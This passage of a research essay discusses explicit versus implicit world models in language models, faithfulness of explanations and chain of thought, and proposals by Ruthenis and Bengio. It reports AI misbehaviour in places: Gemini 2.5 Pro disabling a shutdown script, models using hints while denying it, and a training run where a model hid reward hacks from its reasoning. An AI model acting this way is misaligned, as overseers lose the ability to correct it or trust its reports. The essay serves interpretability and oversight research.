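Some agents already combine the two approaches. According to *OntoAct* (2026), a system called WALL-E uses a language model to predict what will happen, then compares the predictions with what does happen. It turns the mismatches into rules written as code, which can block later actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a broader trend of moving memory, instructions for recurring tasks and rules for communication out of the language model. It compares this to writing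 a shopping list, which replaces recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them. A world model written as a program can also compute what will happen next, which a list cannot do.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) places ways of writing down states and changes on a scale from flexible to formal. Free-form descriptions are at the flexible end, while structured records such as knowledge graphs are easier to track and check.

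### What is in the cupboard, and what people believe is there

An agent that deals with people also has to represent what they believe. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) describes a woman who looks away while somebody moves her mug to a cabinet. A world model that contains only objects would wrongly predict that she will look in the cabinet. To predict what she will do, it must also contain her false belief about where the mug is.

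Fei and Zhao therefore divide the state at time $t$ into a physical part and a mental part:

$$s_t = (s_t^{\text{phy}},\, s_t^{\text{ment}})$$

An action can change either part. In another example, Alice has hidden a present for Bob in the closet and points him towards the kitchen. The present stays where it is, but Bob now thinks it may be in the kitchen. This belief then affects the next physical state, because it determines where Bob will search.

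Their system, MENTIS, turns a story into such a state and works out what one person in the story can observe. For each action the person might take, it predicts the next physical and mental state and scores the result. A fixed rule then picks the action with the best score. Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS with eight language models on stories told in text, images and video. All eight predicted people's decisions best with the full system and did worse without the mental part, especially in scenes between people.

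Replacing the output of individual stages with the correct answer showed that most of the remaining errors came from predicting the next state. In MENTIS, a language model makes that prediction. People can read the states before and after an action, but the rule that connects them is still inside the network rather than written out as it would be in a game's program.

Earlier work also found that writing down people's mental states helps. *Social World Models* (2025) converts stories into records of the environment and of each person's observations, actions and mental state. This improved results for 30 of 35 combinations of language model and task. *SocialDreamer* (2026) keeps a separate physical and mental state for each participant, but these can be either readable records or learned variables inside a network.

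### Programs that run but describe the wrong situation

Inference software cannot check whether a program describes the situation its user had in mind. If the language model mistranslates "A beat B" as "B beat A", the software calculates that A's chance of beating C is 0.375, which is correct for the mistranslated program, but the correct answer for the user's situation is 0.625.

A missing variable can be harder to notice than a wrong line of code. Suppose B had sprained a wrist and was pulling with a strength of only 1. A's win would then be weaker evidence of A's strength. The probability that A is strong would be 2/3 instead of 3/4, and A's chance of beating C would be 0.583. But the program has no variable for injuries, so unless the language model rewrites the program, the answer remains 0.625.

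Games have written rules, so their designers have already decided which variables matter. In more open situations, the language model has to select these variables. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* notes that it is often hard to cover everything that can happen in an environment with code alone.

In November 2026, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues measured such failures in five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, 2026). The models read descriptions of situations with several participants and had to write out the participants, states, possible actions and probabilities of what would happen next, either as a structured list or as Python code.

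Djaffal and colleagues wrote reference versions of nine small games. Language models produced 135 world models for these games. Of these, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average F1 score for agreement with the reference was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

Most of the disagreement came from structure that the language models had added. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added levels of bidding that the description ruled out, and its world model grew to 101 states. A planner using this model would be solving a different game. But the score also penalises harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions allowed several reasonable interpretations.

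In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models made the opposite mistake. They included only 21% to 38% of the expected structure, though most of what they included belonged there. Claude Opus 5 included 72%, but it also added more that did not belong. Djaffal and colleagues derived the expected structure from their own criteria, and people have not yet checked the results independently.

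They also tested whether naming a country changed the world model. In one workplace scenario, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model with 8 states when the prompt named India. When the prompt named the United States and specified a Native American setting, Llama wrote one with 16 states and a longer chain of events. Neither version contained stereotyped language, but a planner could reach different decisions with each. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the language models wrote only one version for each prompt and their answers to identical prompts about the games also varied.

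## Must the internal model be externalised before it can be studied?

People can read a belief graph or a program and change one part of it, which nobody can do reliably with the world model inside a network. One argument for externalising starts from this difference:

1. Some of a language model's errors and biases come from its implicit world model.
2. To find the cause of such an error, researchers have to observe the implicit world model and change parts of it.
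3. No direct method does this reliably.
4. An explicit world model allows both.
5. Researchers must therefore externalise the implicit world model before they can study it.

The first premise holds for some errors. The chatbot that kept suggesting dresses to a man had a false representation of him, whereas a wrong birthday can usually be explained as a guess. The second premise is slightly too strong. Google DeepMind's researchers found out why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script by reading its written reasoning and changing the prompt. But that confusion was about instructions in the prompt. When an error comes from what the weights store, behaviour alone often fits several explanations, as it did with GPT-4o's repeated mistakes.

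Whether the third premise is true depends on what "reliably" means. Natural language autoencoders have helped researchers find the cause of at least one strange behaviour in Claude, but their output also includes made-up details. Editing a model's weights to change one fact often leaves related facts unchanged. No method can read or change an arbitrary fact on demand, but researchers can already study some parts of some implicit world models directly.

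The fourth premise is true, but it is about the explicit world model, while the conclusion is about the implicit one. Changing a belief graph or a program reveals something about the network only if the network would respond in the same way. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the explicit world model matches the implicit one. How closely they match is called the explicit model's fidelity.

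### What the argument could establish

The experiments on Othello-GPT are a counterexample to this conclusion. The researchers never asked the network to write anything down. They needed an explicit board to compare its activations with, and they got it from the rules of the game. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise got their coordinates from databases of places. Studying an implicit world model seems to require an explicit description of what to look for, but that description need not come from the language model. If a probe's output counts as an explicit world model, the conclusion is true but almost trivial, because people can discuss a finding about a network only after somebody has put it into readable form.

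A weaker conclusion is that externalising is useful because it supplies hypotheses, which probes cannot do. Suppose a language model predicts which employees will resign, and cites long commutes as a factor. This explanation may be wrong, but researchers can test it by looking for a representation of commuting distance, changing it and seeing whether the predictions change.

A third conclusion is that an explicit world model should replace the implicit one. If a program contains the correct rules of Connect Four, a planner can use it regardless of what the language model that wrote it represents internally. This makes the program's answers easier to explain, but not the language model's.

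| Conclusion | Must the explicit world model match the implicit one? | Must it match the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalising is necessary for studying the implicit world model | Yes | No |
| It is a useful source of hypotheses | Often enough to make testing worthwhile | No |
| The explicit world model should do the work | No | Yes |

One can support externalising world models without accepting that they must be externalised before they can be studied. Upreti and colleagues call their proposal for explicit world models in agents a design recommendation, and their methods for measuring agents do not depend on it. One of these methods is to examine the agent's activations.

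### How to test fidelity

Researchers could test an explicit world model in four steps:

1. Have the language model write an explicit world model of some subject.
2. Use it to predict the language model's answers to new questions, which the language model answers without seeing what it wrote.
3. Change one premise in the explicit world model, and tell the language model to suppose the same change.
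4. Check whether the answers change in the same way.

The predictions also need a baseline, such as predicting that every answer stays the same. Otherwise, an explicit world model could score well just because most changes don't affect the answers.

The tug-of-war program from the previous section, in which A has beaten B and C is a new player, shows why the third step matters. The language model's answers in this table are invented.

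| Question | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Will A beat C? | 0.625 | 0.62 |
| Will B beat C? | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| A then tears a muscle and becomes weak. Will A beat C? | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After A's injury, will B beat C? | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The first two rows suggest that the program matches the language model almost perfectly. They differ in the last row, where the language model answered as if A had been weak all along. The program describes the game correctly, but to make it describe the language model faithfully, we would have to write the same mistake into it.

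Making an externalised model more accurate can therefore make it less faithful to the language model. When the solver in BeliefBank changed one of Macaw's answers, the graph usually became more accurate but no longer matched what Macaw had said. The repaired graph is better for getting correct answers, but anyone investigating Macaw should keep the original.

Telling a language model to suppose an injury changes only the prompt. If its answers then match the program's, the model and the program behave alike on these questions, but the network may still have no variable for strength. To find out, researchers would have to locate such a variable in the activations, change it and check that the answers shift as the program predicts. That requires the direct methods that are unreliable according to the third premise. Researchers could not show that an explicit world model matches the inside of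 the network if those methods never worked, though they would not need an explicit model to study the network if the methods always did.

Direct methods are often good enough to test for a variable somebody has named, but they are much worse at finding variables nobody has thought of. This is a reason to use explicit world models as a source of hypotheses. Testing through prompts is also useful in its own right, because anyone can do it on a commercial model.

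### Do explanations predict what a model will do?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on explanations of single decisions. They asked 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, to make yes-or-no judgements and explain them. The questions came from seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. One question might describe a man in his forties with chest pain and ask whether he has heart disease.

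A second model, the predictor, then predicted how the first would answer a similar question. In the medical and business datasets, the new case differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The predictor received the original question and answer, and predicted the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides, calculated in the same way as Denamganaï's gain for descriptions of activations. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides one third of the possible improvement.

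Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, every model's explanations helped predict its answers. The gain was between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Mayne and colleagues got a similar result when they used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The same tendencies may instead shape both a model's answers and its explanations. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to chest pain may also tend to write about it, without reporting how it reached its answer. In either case, a language model seems to be a better source of hypotheses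 about itself than another model.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. An explicit world model based on that explanation would contain a rule against intervening and no variable for gender.

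Based on their wider results, Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble explaining how they use the features that matter most to the task, although this example suggests that models hide their social biases. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education as when they did not, and about 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect.

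### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the most common explicit description of how a model arrives at an answer, but researchers have found many cases where it leaves out something that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever option they had picked. In other experiments, reasoning models given a hint in the prompt sometimes used it while stating that they saw none, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

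Researchers can also change the written reasoning. If they cut it short or insert an error and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the text. Šekrst and Geld report that this often happens, and they attribute it to training that rewards the answer regardless of how the model reaches it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes "silent error corrections", where a model fixes a mistake internally but leaves it in the written steps, so the text contains a wrong intermediate state that the network did not use.

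*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It is like the difference between working out a long multiplication on paper and doing it in one's head, then writing down the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

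*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an observer can learn what they need from the text. Even if the model used every step it wrote down, the text may omit the step that matters most. Similarly, a list of true statements about a street plan could omit the one street where the network's map is wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can create such omissions. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage them was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The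 share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone counting only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

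In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from a single small experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same precaution makes sense for any explicit world model meant to describe an implicit one. If training rewards a graph for containing no stereotypes, the language model may learn to leave them out of the graph while still using them.

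Direct methods can help detect such omissions. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its visible reasoning, and reports that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how content moves through the layers as the model writes, not in any single layer. This method uses the implicit computation to check the explicit text, the reverse of what the argument for externalising proposes.

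### Reading the world model where it is

If direct methods improve enough, the third premise will no longer hold. The alignment researcher Ruthenis expected this, and argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) for reading world models inside networks. Ruthenis thought that understanding and editing a future system's world model would be enough to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), even if the system's plans and goals remained opaque. In Ruthenis's view, people could use concepts from the world model to specify what the system should aim for.

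Some concepts may summarise the world so efficiently that any capable learner would acquire them. "Tree" is a plausible example, since knowing that something is a tree allows many predictions about it. Alignment researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, people should recognise many of the concepts in a network's world model.

Second, many parts of a capable system need the same information. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep a separate world model for each activity. But if it argues with its opponent during the game, a heated exchange may explain a careless move, and the opponent's style of play may reveal how they think. It then helps the system to keep its information in one place and in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once, instead of decoding it one feature at a time.

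Ruthenis accepted that the evidence from language models was mixed. For example, after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, prompts about Rome still didn't bring up the tower. Ruthenis suggested that researchers had not yet recognised the unified world model, or that the systems of 2023 were not capable enough to need one. Later evidence is also mixed. Claude seems to use one representation of a country to answer several questions, but GPT-4o's mistakes often changed with the task.

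Commenters on the post pointed out that a consistent format may not be enough. The same people can be grouped by profession or by ethnicity, and a network may learn one grouping but not the other. Even if a concept is natural, the network has to learn it well and people have to be able to understand it. One commenter was very optimistic about finding concepts such as chairs but very pessimistic about finding "human values".

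One of Ruthenis's suggestions was to extract the world model, discard the rest of the system and train a new decision-making component on top of the extracted model. This would also externalise the world model, but from the network's representations instead of its answers. The extraction method would then have to establish that the explicit model is faithful to the internal one, and researchers could not extract the model until they could read the network.

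### Language models as authors

Wong and colleagues avoid this problem because they want an explicit world model, written as a program, to do the reasoning. People can inspect the program's assumptions before it runs, and the result does not depend on whether the language model has a similar program inside it.

An old objection to explicit world models is that they have never worked outside narrow subjects. Wong and colleagues give a similar history, in which researchers built representations by hand for one subject at a time and the software that mapped sentences onto them was brittle. They reply that language models can now do this mapping and write new definitions when the subject changes. The experiments with games support this reply, since Gemini wrote accurate programs for most of them. Gemini's failure with gin rummy and the mismatches that Djaffal and colleagues found show the limits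 of the reply. Translating stated rules has become much easier, but it is still difficult to decide what belongs in the program when nobody has stated the rules.

That decision depends on the language model's implicit world model, which raises another objection. One commenter on Ruthenis's post imagined an agent whose world model consists of ordinary language, equations and code. The language model that runs the agent would still contain parts that are very hard to inspect. As with the missing injuries in the tug-of-war program, the explicit part would not reveal what the language model had failed to account for.

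Another commenter proposed a partial solution in which people would build a readable world model with help from AI systems, then discard those systems. A new decision-maker would learn only from simulations in the readable model, so it could not use knowledge missing from that model. The omissions would remain. Some would show up as wrong predictions about the world, and comparing programs written by different language models could reveal others. But language models often make the same mistakes, so they might all leave out the same thing.

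The wording of an explicit world model could also drift until people can no longer follow it. If a language model writes a world model for its own later use, and training rewards only the results, it may start to use words in unusual senses or encode hidden information in the phrasing. This is a greater danger for prose than for programs. Suppose a variable called `injury` has come to store tiredness. The name doesn't affect how ordinary software runs, so anyone can see what the variable does by changing it and running the program. Researchers can test prose by paraphrasing it and checking whether the language model uses the paraphrase equally well, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with descriptions of activations. Neither check helps much if the explicit world model grows too large for anyone to review.

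Making everything readable may also reduce what a system can do. People can tell at a glance that a large box won't fit into a smaller one. Spelling out every such judgement would take time, and some may be hard to put into words. In the game experiments, though, a program and a planner together usually beat the language model alone. Any loss of ability is likely to be greatest for skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules.

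### A world model made only of symbols

Ruthenis had earlier proposed reading world models inside networks. *Research Agenda* (2025) instead proposes a process that would take in data and produce a world model in a symbolic language, without an agent attached. Interpreting the result would be hard, like understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook, but people know how to do both.

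Ruthenis's evidence that such a world model can exist is that people have one. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet we understand complicated systems by dividing them into parts, for example a body into organs and organs into cells. Ruthenis thinks this works because the world itself has such a structure, and that compression could find it. The goal is the shortest program $P$ that reproduces a large collection of data exactly:

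$$\min_{P}\ \text{length}(P)\quad\text{such that } P \text{ outputs the data}$$

Suppose the data describe 1,000 dogs, of which 997 have four legs. A short program would record once that dogs have four legs and then list the three exceptions, rather than store a number for each dog. To do this, it would have to contain something like the concept of a dog. Ruthenis expects the same at every level, with each general concept holding what the more specific ones share.

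The program should be readable because we measure its length in a language that people already know, such as Python. The program may switch to a language that suits the data better, but it has to define that language first, which adds to its length. A neural network would add a lot of length, because the program would have to list every weight. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest program to introduce unfamiliar concepts in a series of simple steps that people could follow from the beginning.

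This depends on how much of the world has such a structure. If some subject has no short description, the program might have to list millions of weights for it, and that part would be as opaque as a network. Short programs can also be hard to read, as are many of those written in contests to solve a task in the fewest characters. Ruthenis mentions this problem and expects practical work to reduce it.

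The past failures of symbolic learning are a more serious objection here than they are for Wong and colleagues, because no language model is available to write the program. Ruthenis replies that those methods failed because they searched directly among symbolic structures, where it is hard to get from a bad one to a better one. The new process could use any method, including neural networks, as long as its output is symbolic. One commenter, who researches how computers can learn programs from examples, answered that the field has combined its methods with neural networks for years and has long used hierarchies of concepts. The commenter called the goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map" and could not see what Ruthenis would add.

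Ruthenis's account of the remaining work supports this doubt. The process would have to learn concepts from examples, recognise a known concept in new circumstances, and sort raw data into suitable collections of examples. Learning a concept requires recognising its instances, which requires already having the concept. In 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory of the first task well developed, had not yet formalised the second, and had only preliminary ideas for the third.

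Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Roughly, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex, so no short, elegant program can predict everything. Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be readable. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people can find and understand the article they need. The theorem does leave room for this, since it sets a minimum length for the program but doesn't restrict how the program is organised. However, the comparison with Wikipedia assumes that each part can be understood mostly by itself. If a prediction depends on thousands of entries at once, someone could read every entry and still not understand the prediction.

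### Scientist AI

Building a world model without an agent also requires a way to choose which facts are worth learning. One of Ruthenis's critics pointed out that there are endless facts to discover about wrinkles in shirts, including whether they depend on what the sheep that supplied the wool ate. The critic thought that only an agent that wants something can decide what to study. Ruthenis answered that people could make this choice by selecting the data.

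Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They argue that designing experiments does not require an agent, because one can use its probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative. The Scientist AI's two main parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses these theories to answer questions.

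Because several theories may fit the data, the system should take all of them into account. In the usual notation of probability theory, the answer $y$ to a question $x$, given data $D$, has the probability

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{T} P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

where the sum runs over the theories $T$. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action. A theory with a probability of 90% implies that the action is harmless, and one with a probability of 10% implies a 30% chance of harm. The overall chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If people had set a limit of 1%, the Scientist AI would block the action. A system that considered only the most probable theory would allow it. Checking the actions of other AI systems in this way is one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

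People could ask the system to justify its answers in more and more detail, as scientists do when they review each other's work. Bengio and colleagues expect its theories to be mostly interpretable, like those of human science. But there are far too many possible theories to list, so they suggest using neural networks to approximate the inference. Part of the system would still be implicit, and its answers might not follow from the theories it states.

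They reply that the training objective has a single best solution, which the network should approach as it gets more computing power. A particular network may still not have come close to it. Researchers could check this on problems small enough to calculate the sum exactly. If the network's answers differed from the exact ones, its stated theories would not faithfully describe how it answers, much like a chain of thought that leaves out the hint.
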